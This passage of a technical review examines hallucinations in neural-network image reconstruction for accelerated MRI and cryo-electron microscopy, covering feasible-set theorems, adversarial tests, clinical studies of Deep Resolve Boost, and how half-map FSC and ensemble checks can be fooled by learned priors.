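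The last of the main theorems shows when some transfer is inevitable. It applies when all the method's outputs are realistic and the feasible set of a reading has a diameter above zero. For any η below half that diameter, the method will transfer a detail of size η onto some feasible object if either of two conditions holds. The first is that the method is very stable, so that noise never moves its outputs further than η from one of its answers to the reading. The second is that it is consistent and its outputs for that reading lie within η of each other. A network that returns a single image automatically meets the requirement about spread. The details, which Iagaru and colleagues call small, are small only relative to the feasible set and can be as large as a tumour or a building when that set is wide.

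The theorem still applies when noise is added to the training data, a common way to make networks more stable. The remedy is to shrink the feasible sets, by measuring more or by narrowing the model set. Narrowing the model set is safe only if it still contains the real objects. If it contains only spots in the left pixel, a reading of 10 has one feasible object, (10, 0), and under the theory no hallucination can occur. But the theory then does not cover the object (5, 5), which the network still gets wrong. A new kind of particle or an unknown protein fold may also lie outside the model set and be reconstructed incorrectly.

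### Measuring the ambiguity in a database

Nobody can list all realistic brains, so Iagaru and colleagues estimate the diameters from databases. Their first algorithm applies the forward model to every stored object. For each reading, it then finds the objects whose data agree with that reading to within the noise and calculates the distances between them. The second takes the largest distance for each reading.

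With a database of (10, 0), (5, 5) and (3, 4), a reading of 10 and a noise bound of 0.5, the first two objects are feasible and the estimated diameter is 7.07. Adding (0, 10) to the database raises it to 14.14. Adding objects never lowers the estimate or takes it past the true diameter, and Iagaru and colleagues prove that it converges to the true diameter if the objects are independent samples from a distribution that gives every region of the model set a nonzero probability. Until then, half the estimate is a valid lower bound on the worst-case error, but the full estimate may be too small to serve as an upper bound.

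The algorithms found no useful feasible sets when they searched a database of more than 16,500 brain MRI slices, using simulated scans eight times faster than full ones. Even the most similar data from two slices differed by more than noise, since a trained network could still reproduce the details that distinguished the slices. The scans may still have been ambiguous, because 16,500 slices are a tiny sample of all possible brains.

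For linear instruments, the researchers also cut a detail from one scan, kept only its null-space part (the part the instrument cannot record), and blended it into a second scan. This hardly changed the second scan's raw data. If the altered image still looks realistic, no method can tell from the data which version is true. If the detail has degraded into a smear, the instrument records most of it, and a reconstruction of it that fits the data deserves more trust.

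Blood vessels and a cyst of the pineal gland remained recognizable in the MRI scans after this treatment. The U-Net's reconstructions from the altered data showed none of the pasted details, so the network would have missed the cyst in a patient who had one. Much of a mass from another scan disappeared, which means that the accelerated scan does record a substantial part of it. The risk of missing a lesion therefore depends on its shape as well as on how much the scan is accelerated.

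To compare errors with the theoretical floor, Iagaru and colleagues pasted the brain's central ventricle, a fluid-filled cavity, from one scan into another 2,000 times. They kept 1,686 pairs of original and altered scans, after removing pairs whose data differed too much, whose reconstructions did not fit the data, or whose reconstructions differed too much from each other. The U-Net's worst-case error on the remaining pairs was rarely as low as the floor but was of the same order of magnitude. The share of pairs kept is not an error rate, because the selection favoured pairs whose two versions could not be told apart from the data.

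The automatic search worked better on images from the Sentinel-2 satellites, which a diffusion model sharpened from 10 metres per pixel to 2.5. The researchers had only 179 pairs of images, so they cut the sharp ones into patches of 16 by 16 pixels, each matching a 4 by 4 patch in the coarse image. This gave more than 160,000 patches, enough to find many that shared nearly the same coarse version. The model's worst-case errors did reach the floor. Iagaru and colleagues infer that its predictions lay near the centre of the feasible set, much like answering (5, 5) to a reading of 10, and were less sharp as a result.

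The search treats each patch separately, so it can propose farmland in the middle of a forest. Such a patch is consistent with the coarse data but unlikely in context, so the patch-by-patch estimate may overstate how ambiguous a whole image is.

### When repeated reconstructions agree on an error

A generative network can produce many reconstructions from one measurement, and users commonly distrust the image where these samples disagree. This works for the two-pixel camera if the training images had spots in either pixel equally often. About half the samples are then (10, 0) and half (0, 10), so each pixel varies by 5 around its average, and the user can see from this spread that the data do not determine the answer.

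If all the training spots were in the left pixel, a hundred samples will all be (10, 0), so their spread is zero, but the error is still 7.07. The samples show only alternatives that the prior contains, so their agreement measures how confident the prior is, not how much information the data contain. Iagaru and colleagues make the same objection to published methods of this kind, which may present a hallucination as a high-confidence feature when the network's outputs differ from the true distribution of objects. Training a second network on the same images is unlikely to reveal this mismatch, but replacing the learned prior with a different one can.

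The inevitability theorem shows that if all the samples are realistic, fit the data, and lie closer together than half the diameter of the feasible set, there is some feasible object onto which they all transfer a false detail. A narrow ensemble is therefore reassuring only if the feasible set is also narrow, which the ensemble's spread alone cannot establish.

In one test, the U-Net reconstructed an MRI scan with a pasted anomaly 11 times, with different noise each time. All 11 outputs were within 0.0000133 brightness units per pixel of an image without the anomaly and at least 0.00125 units from the true image, which contained the anomaly, about 94 times as far. In another test, Iagaru and colleagues drew 11 samples from the diffusion model for a satellite image with an altered detail. Seven were close enough to the wrong version to meet the theorem's condition, so a user who went by the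 majority would have accepted that version.

Another approach calibrates the uncertainty against known cases. Li, Rosellon-Inclan and colleagues (2025), in *CHEM*, first break an image into wavelets or shearlets, which are small patterns with a definite position, size and, for shearlets especially, direction. They put an interval around the network's prediction for each pattern, then use N images with known ground truth to adjust the interval's width so that the true value falls outside it with a probability between α − 1/(N + 1) and α, where α is a rate the user chooses. The procedure, a form of conformal prediction, needs no formula for the noise or the objects, but the calibration images and the new image must be independent samples from the same population.

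The CHEM score measures how far the truth lies outside these intervals, averaged over patterns and test images, with a cap so that one extreme error can't dominate. Computing it therefore requires ground truth for the test images too. In trials on galaxy images and ordinary photographs, Li and colleagues found that networks with similar accuracy could have different hallucination scores, so the score adds information to a comparison of average errors. Their definition of hallucination is broader than this report's, because an omitted feature can also put the truth outside the interval.

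The guarantee holds on average over a population, so the intervals can still miss the truth every time for a rare kind of object. Suppose 95 per cent of objects with a sum of 10 are (10, 0), the other 5 per cent are (5, 5), and α is 10 per cent. Intervals of zero width around (10, 0) satisfy the guarantee, although they miss the truth for every (5, 5). A scientist looking for something unusual is interested in those rare cases. Even the average guarantee no longer holds if the new object comes from a population that the calibration images do not represent, as the children's brains did for the network trained on adults.

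### From possible errors to error rates

The proofs establish that a damaging object exists among those that fit the data, but not how likely it is to be the one in the scanner. If 999 in 1,000 objects with a sum of 10 are (10, 0) and one is (5, 5), a network that always answers (10, 0) is wrong once in 1,000 cases. If the two objects are equally common, it is wrong half the time. The feasible set contains the same two objects in both examples, and its diameter is 7.07, so the diameter alone can't distinguish a tolerable instrument from a useless one.

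How much harm a detail does also depends on what it means. The theory measures a detail's size with a norm, a formula for the distance between two images, and Iagaru and colleagues leave it to experts in each field to decide which sizes matter. A faint line that changes a diagnosis can have a smaller norm than a harmless change in texture.

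## Tests against known images: MRI

Researchers can conveniently test MRI reconstructions against a known image. They record a full scan, delete some of its frequencies to imitate a faster scan, have a neural network reconstruct the image from the rest, and compare the result with the image from the full scan. The full scan contains the frequencies that the network had to fill in, but it is an imperfect ground truth because it also contains noise and any blur from the patient's movements.

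### Filling in a fourfold scan

A scanner records an image's frequencies line by line in a grid called k-space. A 320-by-320-pixel image needs 320 lines, so a scan with fourfold acceleration records only 80. It might keep 24 neighbouring lines at the centre, which hold the coarse pattern of the image, and spread the other 56 over the rest of the grid.

Skipping lines makes distant parts of the image overlap. If the scanner records only every fourth frequency from a column of eight pixels, the data determine only two numbers, the total brightness of pixels 1, 3, 5 and 7 and the total brightness of pixels 2, 4, 6 and 8. If pixel 3 has brightness 8 and the others are dark, the simplest reconstruction, zero-filling, sets the skipped frequencies to zero and gives (2, 0, 2, 0, 2, 0, 2, 0), which turns one spot into four fainter ones. This error, in which real signal appears in the wrong place,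 is called aliasing.

A network with a data-consistency step removes the copies by alternating that step with a trained stage. The trained stage might reduce the pattern to a single spot but make it too faint, giving (0, 0, 6, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0). The first total is now 6 when it should be 8, so the data-consistency step spreads the missing 2 evenly over pixels 1, 3, 5 and 7, giving (0.5, 0, 6.5, 0, 0.5, 0, 0.5, 0). The trained stage deletes the faint copies again, and the next data-consistency step adds the missing 1.5. The shortfall shrinks by a quarter in each round, so the spot approaches its true brightness of 8. If the trained stage had placed the spot in pixel 5, the loop would have ended with a spot of brightness 8 there, because the difference between the two columns lies in the null space.

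Real scanners reduce this ambiguity by using several receiver coils. Each coil is most sensitive to the tissue nearest to it, so it records a differently weighted sum of the overlapping pixels. Four sufficiently different coils could in principle separate four overlapping pixels without any learned prior, although the separation amplifies noise when the coils are too alike. A fourfold scan therefore doesn't leave three quarters of the image to guesswork. This technique, called parallel imaging, is older than the networks. Haller and colleagues (2025) note in *The current status of AI accelerated MRI techniques in clinical use* that hospitals can combine the two, though this adds complexity.

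The acceleration factor also overstates the time saved. In *Enhancing Hippocampal Subfield Visualization Through Deep Learning Reconstructed MRI Scans*, a conventional scan with twofold acceleration took 3 minutes 51 seconds, and a fourfold scan with a commercial learned reconstruction took 2 minutes 37 seconds, about a third less.

### The tests of 2020

In *On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction and the potential costs of AI* (2020), Vegard Antun and colleagues tested the networks of the time in three ways. The first test added a tiny disturbance, calculated to do as much damage as possible, and some networks produced severe artifacts. The second added a small structure, such as a tumour, which did not always survive the reconstruction. The third changed the number of frequencies in the scan, and some networks produced worse images when they received more data.

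That last result is the strangest, because an extra measurement can only narrow down the possible objects. A network trained on one sampling pattern probably learns to undo the specific aliasing that pattern causes. Adding data changes the aliasing, so the learned correction no longer fits.

These tests were deliberately difficult, but the fastMRI challenge of the same year used ordinary clinical scans. Researchers at New York University and Facebook organised it, and Muckley and colleagues reported it in *Results of the 2020 fastMRI challenge for machine learning MR image reconstruction*. The organisers supplied data from 7,299 brain scans and held back the full data of 894 of them for the evaluation. Contestants reconstructed scans with fourfold and eightfold acceleration, and a separate track tested their networks on scanners absent from the training data. Eight groups submitted 19 entries.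 The organisers ranked the entries by structural similarity to the full scan, and radiologists then judged the leading ones by how well they showed disease. The same team came first in the similarity ranking and the radiologists' assessment.

Iagaru and colleagues point out that even the highest-ranked entries contained hallucinations. One reconstruction showed a sulcus, a groove in the brain's surface, that was absent from the patient's full scan. The radiologists' agreement with the similarity score supports the order of the entries, but it doesn't show that any entry was free of errors.

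### What later methods changed

Developers responded in several ways, which Buğday, Saeys and Peck (2026), in *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations*, review before describing their own test. Some moved the network inside the older kind of calculation. The MoDL method, for example, looks for the image x that minimises

½‖y − f(x)‖² + λ‖x − D(x)‖²

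where D is a network trained to remove noise and λ sets its influence. The second term is small when D finds little noise to remove, so the network takes the place of a handwritten prior.

Other groups changed the training or the design of the network. Cheng and colleagues had found a reconstruction that removed the evidence of a torn meniscus from a knee scan. They trained their networks to withstand disturbances calculated to hide small features. Colbrook, Antun and Hansen designed a family of networks, FIRENETs, with mathematical guarantees of stability.

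Researchers still disagree about how much trained networks differ from older methods in their vulnerability to disturbances. Darestani and colleagues reported in 2021 that both were vulnerable to disturbances tailored to the method under attack. Genzel and colleagues found in 2022 that networks were resilient. Buğday and colleagues think most of the literature favours the older methods but see no consensus.

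Their own study tried to make two established networks add a short white line to the centre of the reconstructed image and leave the rest unchanged. The networks were a pretrained U-Net and a pretrained end-to-end VarNet, which has the looped design with data-consistency steps. To produce the line, the researchers calculated small changes to the raw data from knee and brain scans in the fastMRI collection. No raw value could change by more than one millionth in the units of the data set.

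That limit is hard to interpret without the scale of the data, so the table below shows how much the changes affected the images. The first two columns of numbers give the normalised root mean squared error, which is roughly the typical change in a pixel relative to the brightness of the image. "Before the network" refers to a simple zero-filled image. The last column gives the structural similarity between the network's outputs with and without the disturbance.

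| Network and scans | Change before the network | Change after the network | Similarity after the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| U-Net, single-coil knee | 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.95 |
| U-Net, multi-coil knee | 0.02 | 0.23 | 0.82 |
| U-Net, multi-coil brain | 0.01 | 0.76 | 0.68 |
| VarNet, multi-coil knee | 0.02 | 0.42 | 0.93 |
| VarNet, multi-coil brain | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.98 |

The networks thus amplified a disturbance of one or two per cent at least tenfold. The VarNet was much steadier than the U-Net on brains. On knees, which network changed more depends on the score used, so there is no simple ranking of the two designs. The damage also spread well beyond the white line. The outputs showed sulci that did not exist and knee joints of a different shape, but still looked biologically plausible.

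Standard image scores showed the change, but only because the researchers could compare against the undisturbed reconstruction. A hospital would have only one set of raw data. Buğday and colleagues reconstructed the same data with an older method, which uses a handwritten prior, and measured how far each network's output differed from it, hoping that disturbed scans would stand out. The scores for disturbed and undisturbed scans overlapped almost entirely, presumably because the network and the older method already differ a good deal on ordinary scans. The one exception, an odd peak in the similarity scores for the U-Net's brain images, did not recur with the other network or the other scans.

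The experiment by Buğday and colleagues doesn't establish their conclusion that such hallucinations can easily arise from noise alone, because it used only disturbances found by deliberate search, not random ones. Suppose changes to 102,400 raw values each strengthen or weaken a false line by one unit, depending on the sign of the change. Choosing every sign to strengthen the line gives a total of 102,400 units, whereas random signs mostly cancel and typically give √102,400 = 320 units. Scanner noise can be stronger than the study's disturbances, and a network's response isn't a simple sum, so this calculation doesn't rule out that noise could easily cause hallucinations. But it does show that a successful search is weak evidence of how often noise would produce the same result.

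The study also compared each network's reconstructions before and after a disturbance, rather than comparing them with a full scan. It therefore measured how unstable the reconstructions were, but not how accurate they had been originally.

### Artifacts in a commercial product

Radiology departments already use Deep Resolve Boost, a learned reconstruction method. Its maker, Siemens Healthineers, describes it in *Deep Resolve Boost* as a system that goes from raw data to image and offers three strengths of denoising. Hakim, Rohner and colleagues compared accelerated brain scans processed this way with standard ones in *Deep Resolve Boost in 2D MRI for Neuroradiology*, a clinical study in the American Journal of Neuroradiology. Iagaru and colleagues quote the study's main results.

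Image quality was good or fair in 94.5 per cent of the accelerated sequences (a sequence is one series of images with particular scanner settings) and at least as good as in the standard acquisition in 95.7 per cent. However, 84.8 per cent of the accelerated sequences contained new artifacts, commonly in the brainstem and deep grey matter, and artifacts were more pronounced in 27.3 per cent. Anatomical outlines were also less clear in some important regions, including the hippocampus and cerebellum.

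Iagaru and colleagues take these results as evidence that hallucinations in MRI are not rare. But the clinical study counted artifacts, a wider category. An artifact is any image feature that does not correspond to the tissue, even if it looks unnatural or did not come from the method's prior.

Several other causes are common in accelerated scans. *Deep learning reconstruction of accelerated MRI* explains that skipping data introduces artifacts and increases noise, whatever software is used afterwards. Song and Kim (2025), in *Research strategy for improving aliasing artifacts caused by DRB (Deep Resolve Boost)*, investigated aliasing in scans of the lower spine. They tested different parallel imaging settings and an additional coil as remedies, both of which affect how overlapping signals are separated. The misplaced signal in aliasing comes from the patient's own body. *Deep learning enhances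 fast brain MRI*, a report on a 2026 study, warns that a network can also fail to remove artifacts already in the original images.

Some of the new artifacts in the Deep Resolve Boost study come much closer to hallucination. In two patients, the accelerated images looked slightly better overall and less noisy than the standard ones but showed new signals in the temporal lobes that could be mistaken for disease. Other sequences from the same examinations, including high-resolution 3D images, confirmed that there were no lesions. They did not show whether the false signals came from the network, the skipped data or patient movement between scans.

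The 84.8 per cent figure shows that new faults were common in a product that readers rated well. It is not the share of patients with a false lesion, or the share of sequences in which the network invented something.

### Studies in which readers preferred or accepted the learned images

Reconstructing the same raw data with and without the network can isolate the network's contribution. *Deep Learning-Based Image Quality Enhancement Combining Denoising and Super-Resolution* did this for breast MRI, using Deep Resolve Boost and a companion product that sharpens the image. The learned version had a significantly better signal-to-noise ratio, and readers found structures easier to see. Readers also perceived much more contrast, although measured contrast hardly increased. The study attributes this to stronger boundaries and less noise. Because the patient, coils and sampling were identical,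 the network must have caused every difference between the two images. However, the comparison cannot establish which version was right where they differed, because neither is the ground truth.

In other studies, the same patients had separate conventional and accelerated scans, which is closer to what a hospital would do. One such comparison covered 26 patients and a range of routine brain, head and spine examinations. According to *Deep learning MRI halves time while preserving quality*, a trade-press report on it, the learned reconstruction cut scan time by 51.6 per cent, and readers who did not know which scan was which rated the quality as comparable. The readers often disagreed with one another, which makes a real difference harder to detect, so "comparable" is weaker evidence than it would be from consistent readers. The learned images also had distinctive artifacts.

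The case for learned reconstruction is strong in children, who find it hard to lie still and often need sedation. *Deep learning improves image quality* applied it to very fast brain scans that tolerate movement. The blurred zone at edges shrank from 1.35 to 0.90 millimetres on average, and lesions became easier to see. The fast scans had fewer motion artifacts than slower high-resolution scans of children without sedation, and showed lesions about equally well. A network that occasionally errs may still be the better choice when movement would ruin a conventional image.

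*Optimizing Image Quality with High-Resolution, Deep-Learning-Based Diffusion-Weighted Imaging in Breast Cancer Patients* compared standard and learned scans of 38 women with known tumours. The learned scans took 22 per cent less time and improved image quality and diagnostic confidence, but one reader saw significantly more artifacts in them. Tumours measured about 6 per cent smaller than on a contrast-enhanced reference scan in both the learned and the standard images, so the network had not noticeably changed how large they appeared. This comparison tests the content of the images more specifically than a quality score does. Because every patient had a tumour, the study could not show how often the network would add a false one to an image of a healthy breast.

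### How a better image can contain a false lesion

Images in a single study can have both high quality and frequent artifacts. If the percentages for Deep Resolve Boost refer to the same set of sequences, at least 80.5 per cent of them must have had both a new artifact and quality no worse than the standard scan (95.7 + 84.8 − 100). Both findings can be true because the readers judged quality over the whole image and artifacts in particular places.

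The same is true of numerical scores, because they average over the whole image. For example, if an image of 320 by 320 pixels has the same true brightness everywhere, a conventional reconstruction might be noisy, with a typical error of 10 per cent in each pixel. A network might halve that error to 5 per cent but add a false lesion of 10 by 10 pixels, in which the brightness is wrong by a further 50 per cent. The lesion covers about 0.1 per cent of the image, so it raises the root mean squared error only from 5 to about 5.2 per cent. By this measure, the network's image is almost twice as accurate as the conventional one, despite the false lesion.

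A score restricted to the region of the lesion would expose the error, but computing it requires knowing where the lesion is. Researchers have since added pathology labels to the fastMRI scans, which provide this information for diseases that a radiologist has already marked. Without such labels, evaluators can ask readers to find and count false and missing structures instead of rating the image as a whole.

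Readers may also miss changes that affect computer analysis of the images. *AI Is Making MRI Smarter* (Pierce, 2026) describes an August 2026 study in which learned reconstruction significantly altered some radiomic features, which are numerical measurements of texture, intensity and spatial pattern. Researchers hope to use such measurements to predict how a tumour will develop or respond to treatment. If one hospital switches to learned reconstruction and another does not, their measurements may differ even though the tumours are alike and both sets of images look good.

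Rare errors are also hard to rule out because doing so takes many patients. Suppose a study of 26 patients finds no false lesions. If the true rate were 11 per cent, the chance of this result would be 0.89^26, or about 5 per cent. The study could therefore exclude rates well above one patient in nine, but not a rate of one in twenty or one in a hundred. To exclude a rate of one in a hundred with the same confidence, researchers would need about 300 patients with no false lesions, and a reliable second scan of each patient to confirm it.

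## Tests against known structures: cryo-electron microscopy

Cryo-EM researchers cannot record a better version of the same data for comparison, as MRI researchers can with a full scan, because an electron dose strong enough for a clean picture would destroy the molecule. They instead test their networks on images simulated from a known structure, or on real images of molecules whose structures are already established. The structures in public databases are models that people built from earlier data, and some of them are wrong. *Validation*, a set of teaching slides by Sobolev (2026), shows a model published in 2025 that has a correlation of zero with its own map.

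### How refinement works and where a network can enter

After particle picking, the software has a stack of noisy images and a crude three-dimensional starting map. It then refines the map in rounds:

1. It calculates how the current map would look from many directions.
2. It compares each particle image with these views to estimate the molecule's orientation. RELION gives every possible orientation a weight instead of choosing the best one.
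3. It merges the images into a new map according to these estimates.
4. It filters the new map to suppress noise, and the filtered map becomes the reference for the next round.

The prior enters in step 4. RELION's standard prior assumes only that density varies smoothly, so the filter weakens fine detail wherever noise dominates. Biologists also know, for instance, that proteins are chains folded into helices and sheets and that the density of the surrounding solvent is flat. *Exploiting prior knowledge about biological macromolecules in cryo-EM structure determination* (Kimanius, Zickert and colleagues, 2021) proposed using a trained denoiser to bring such knowledge into step 4.

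A laboratory can also apply a network once, to the finished map. This is safer because the conventional map still exists and anyone can compare the two. If the network runs inside the refinement loop, any false helix it adds becomes part of the reference. The next round aligns the particle images partly to that helix, and through template bias their noise adds up to a faint copy of it in the new average, even before the network processes that average. Switching the network off for the last round therefore does not restore an unbiased map.

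A simple model shows how the error can build up. Suppose the network adds one unit of false density in every round, and alignment carries a share r of the reference's false density into the next average. After many rounds, the average holds r/(1 − r) units before the network acts, which is 1 unit if r is 0.5 and 9 units if r is 0.9. Nobody knows the real share, and it may not be constant. It should be larger for small molecules and noisy images, where the data do less to correct the alignment. These are also the cases where laboratories most want a network's help.

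### Two half-maps with the same prior

Cryo-EM has a standard check for features that come from noise. The software splits the particle images at random into two halves, refines each half separately and compares the two half-maps. Real structure should appear in both, whereas noise should differ. The comparison, called Fourier shell correlation (FSC), covers one narrow band of spatial frequencies, or shell, at a time:

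FSC = Σ F₁F₂* / √(Σ|F₁|² Σ|F₂|²)

F₁ and F₂ are the Fourier components of the half-maps in that shell. The star marks the complex conjugate, which makes the product large and positive when two waves have the same phase. An FSC of 1 means perfect agreement, and unrelated maps score about 0. The map's reported resolution is the level of detail at which the FSC first drops below a threshold, usually 0.143. Resolution is measured in ångströms (Å), each a tenth of a nanometre, and a smaller number means finer detail.

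The threshold looks low because it applies to the half-maps, which are noisier than the full map. *Refinement of cryo-EM 3D maps with a self-supervised denoising model* (2024) explains that if each half-map contains the same signal with power S and independent noise with power N, the FSC equals S/(S + N). At 0.143, or one seventh, the noise in each half-map has six times the power of the signal. Averaging the two halves reduces the noise to three times the signal power, so the full map's correlation with a noise-free map is √(1/4) = 0.5.

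The calculation assumes that the halves share only the signal. Processing both with one network can break this assumption, because the network's training is the same for both even though the particle images differ. If the network adds the same false detail with power B to both halves, and that detail is unrelated to the signal, the FSC becomes (S + B)/(S + B + N). With no signal, B = 1 and N = 6 give 0.143, just enough to pass. If the network also reduces the noise from 6 to 1, the FSC rises to 0.5.

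In their 2021 study, Kimanius and colleagues took 543 atomic structures, all solved by X-ray crystallography rather than cryo-EM, and simulated sets of 10,000 noisy images from them at three signal strengths. They refined each set in RELION and saved more than 25,000 intermediate maps. They trained a U-Net to predict the true map from each intermediate map, then put the network inside the refinement loop and tested it on four other proteins at four signal strengths.

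In every test, refinement with the network produced maps closer to the true ones than standard refinement did. In the easiest cases, its maps were as accurate as, or slightly more accurate than, a map calculated with the true orientations, so the network was supplying correct information that perfect alignment alone could not. For the hardest protein, which was small and nearly spherical, the half-map FSC greatly overstated the resolution at the three lowest signal strengths. Both half-maps contained the same sharp features, which looked like protein but did not match the known structure. Without the known structure, the FSC would have been the main evidence of quality, and it would have supported the false features.

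The researchers traced the problem to coarse maps. The network helped little on maps with a resolution worse than 10 Å, and fewer than 2 per cent of the training maps were that coarse. The researchers therefore gave the network no influence until the half-maps agreed to 10 Å, full influence once they agreed to 4.5 Å, and proportional influence in between. This weighting largely removed the false resolution without making the maps worse.

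The test was easier than real work because the test images came from the same simulation as the training images, and every refinement started from a blurred copy of the correct structure. The results show that a learned prior can improve a map and that it can make the FSC misleading, but they do not show how often either would happen with microscope data.

### Blush regularisation

Three years later, *Data-driven regularization lowers the size barrier of cryo-EM structure determination* (Kimanius, Jamali and colleagues, 2024) described the earlier problems as overfitting and hallucination, and presented a replacement called Blush regularisation, which is now part of RELION.

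Blush learns from experimental maps instead of atomic models. The training set contains 422 pairs of half-maps from the Electron Microscopy Data Bank (EMDB), a public archive, all with a reported resolution better than 4 Å. As in Noise2Noise, the network receives one half-map with added noise and learns to predict the other. The developers chose not to blur the input more than the target, which would have taught the network to sharpen, because of the risk of invented detail. During training they also fed the network its own output up to five times to teach it to suppress artefacts caused by repeated use. They used masks to teach it to smooth out solvent and other disordered regions.

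Training on half-maps does not remove every bias, because the network cannot distinguish a false feature from signal if both half-maps of a training pair share it. The developers removed maps with obvious artefacts by hand, but this would not catch subtle ones.

A second safeguard, spectral trailing, limits which details the network can influence. In each round, the program calculates the FSC before denoising and finds where it falls below 0.143. It then denoises both half-maps and removes any detail finer than a limit set two shells short of that point. The network never processes the final map. In a test on PfCRT, a malaria parasite's drug-resistance protein, the reported resolution was 3.4 Å and the finest detail kept from the network's output was 3.5 Å.

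The 2024 study compared Blush with standard refinement on real data. In the table below, completeness is the share of amino acids that an automatic model-building program placed within 3 Å of their positions in a reference model.

| Sample | Resolution, standard | Resolution, Blush | Completeness, standard | Completeness, Blush |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PfCRT | 3.8 Å | 3.4 Å | 84% | 97% |
| Ste2, a small membrane receptor | 3.8 Å | 3.4 Å | 19% | 43% |
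| Yeast spliceosome, refined in four parts | varies by part | better in every part | 32% | 48% |

Two other samples had no usable map without Blush. One was a filament of tau, a protein that forms them in some brain diseases. Standard refinement reached 5.0 Å, too coarse to separate strands 4.7 Å apart. Blush reached 2.8 Å, and the program built all 15 ordered amino acids. The other was a 40-kilodalton complex of a small protein and RNA, close to the predicted minimum mass for cryo-EM. Several standard strategies failed on it. With Blush, the map reached 2.5 Å, and the program built 97 per cent of the protein and 33 of the 42 RNA units.

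The filament is strong evidence that Blush does more than copy its training set, because no structure in that set had helical symmetry. The PfCRT map also agreed better with a published atomic model built before Blush existed. But that model came from the same microscope data, so the agreement can confirm only that Blush recovers what experts had already seen there, not that they were right.

For PfCRT, the team also ran a noise-substitution test. They randomised the phases of all detail finer than 4 Å, leaving only noise at that scale, and repeated the refinement. Any agreement between half-maps beyond 4 Å would then have to come from the processing. They turned off spectral trailing to make the test harder and still found no overfitting.

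This is good evidence that Blush did not turn pure noise into fine detail in this data set. A network could still pass the test and add false features in two ways. The test does not cover false features coarser than 4 Å, and half-maps processed by the same network can share them. A network that adds nothing to pure noise may also complete a faint real signal, for instance by extending a visible stretch of helix past the point where the chain becomes disordered. The test would not trigger this, because randomised phases contain no faint signal to complete.

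The developers narrowed their claim between preprint and publication. In the preprint of *Data-driven regularisation lowers the size barrier of cryo-EM structure determination*, Kimanius, Jamali and colleagues (2023) wrote that protein-like features near the resolution limit "cannot be the result of hallucination" by the denoiser. The published paper claims only that the denoiser cannot directly cause an overestimate of the resolution. The later wording is easier to defend. Spectral trailing keeps the network away from the finest detail, but the network still shapes the reference used to align the images, and a false loop several ångströms wide is well within the range of detail the network can affect.

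### Networks applied to finished maps

Most map-sharpening networks change the density values of the finished map directly, whereas ordinary sharpening multiplies each band of frequencies by a factor. The networks' training targets are made using atomic models. DeepEMhancer's targets were maps that another program had sharpened using an atomic structure, and EMReady's were maps simulated from atomic models.

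Berkeley, Cook and Herzik (2024), in *Machine learning approaches to cryoEM density modification*, tested DeepEMhancer, EMReady and a third network, EM-GAN, on seven good maps that contained more than protein. They also tested PHENIX RESOLVE, a statistical method without a neural network. They scored the results with the Q-score, which measures how well a map resolves each atom of a model. EMReady and EM-GAN generally improved the protein's Q-scores, and DeepEMhancer slightly lowered them. For ligands, the smaller molecules and ions bound to a protein, all three networks did significantly worse than conventional sharpening.

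The averages hide cases in which a network removed a molecule or ion entirely. DeepEMhancer and EMReady removed the oxygen from a map of haemoglobin, the protein that carries it. EMReady deleted a sodium ion from an enzyme, and the other two networks weakened it. All three removed the anaesthetic bupivacaine from its binding site in a sodium channel. A chemist using those maps to design a better drug would have seen the protein more clearly but found the binding site empty.

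The networks also changed a quantity that a biologist might want to measure. One amino acid in the proteasome, a protein-degrading machine, can sit in two positions. In the conventional map, 53 per cent of the molecules had it in one position and 47 per cent in the other. After the networks processed the map, the split averaged 67 to 32. PHENIX RESOLVE, by contrast, made the less common position easier to see. A network that has learned what a typical protein looks like may treat a second position as noise.

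Berkeley and colleagues suggest that training data explain much of this. Most of the usable signal in a map comes from protein, and many atomic models omit ligands that were present in the sample, so the training maps calculated from those models include examples in which the target output is an empty pocket. It is still hard to predict which ligands will disappear, since the haem group that holds the oxygen survived. The study covers only seven maps and the software versions of early 2024. *Improving cryo-EM maps by resolution-dependent and heterogeneity-aware deep learning* has since introduced a successor, EMReady2, for which the results may differ.

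The study measured missing density much better than false density. A Q-score is calculated only around the model's atoms, so a false blob elsewhere does not lower it. The researchers also readjusted the model to each processed map before scoring, which can move atoms to fit misplaced density. Other common scores have similar gaps. Sobolev lists one correlation that covers only the region within a fixed distance of the model's atoms, and another that also includes the strongest peaks of the experimental map. Strong false density would lower the second score, but so would a real ligand missing from the model.

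False density is harder to count than missing density. An evaluator could add up all density far from any atom of the known structure, but with real data some of it would belong to water, lipids or unmodelled parts of the chain. Developers generally report how well maps and models fit each other. *CryoTEN*, which presents a newer network trained on 1,295 maps, reports better fit scores and better automatically built models, but warns that the network can still damage water and ligand regions. A better fit shows that the map became more like the known structure where that structure has atoms, but it doesn't measure how often the network invents density elsewhere.

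### Measuring what a network added

Half-maps can reveal more if the laboratory keeps the versions from before the network. Palovcak, Asarnow and colleagues (2020), in *Enhancing the signal-to-noise ratio and generating contrast for cryo-EM images*, measured the bias that a denoising network introduces, and the 2024 paper on self-supervised denoising applies their derivation to maps. Let M₁ and M₂ be the raw half-maps and D₁ and D₂ the denoised ones. Each denoised map contains the signal, some leftover noise and a bias that both halves share. If the noise is independent of everything else, the power of the bias is

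cov(D₁, D₂) + cov(M₁, M₂) − cov(M₁, D₂) − cov(M₂, D₁)

where cov is the covariance, an average product that is zero for unrelated maps. Suppose there is no real signal and the network adds the same false detail, with power 1, to both halves. The denoised maps then have a covariance of 1 with each other, the other three terms are zero, and the bias is 1. The FSC of the denoised maps alone would have counted this detail as signal.

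The bias is also 1 if the network erases a real signal of power 1, because then only the raw maps have a covariance. It is 1 again if the network correctly doubles the signal's amplitude, as sharpening might. The total therefore measures change rather than error, although the separate terms can show which kind of change occurred. It also covers a whole frequency shell, so it cannot show which loop in the structure is suspicious. If the network was used during refinement, the raw half-maps may already share false density from the alignment, and the formula would count that as signal.

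An omission test can check whether a particular feature of a map comes from the images. In its traditional form, a scientist deletes a known part of the molecule, such as a helix, from the reference and refines the map against the full set of images. If the helix returns, it must have come from the images, because it was not in the reference. If the refinement uses a trained network, the helix can also return because the network has learned that proteins usually have one in such a place. It would then appear in both half-maps, and their agreement would not be evidence that it came from the images.

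The test works again if the scientist removes the helix from the images too. Software can already subtract part of a molecule's signal from particle images, and the spliceosome comparison used this to align parts that move independently. If the helix still reappears, either the network invented it or the subtraction left traces of it. Using images simulated without the helix rules out leftover traces. A network that passes this test might still invent a different part, particularly a short loop that resembles many in its training set.

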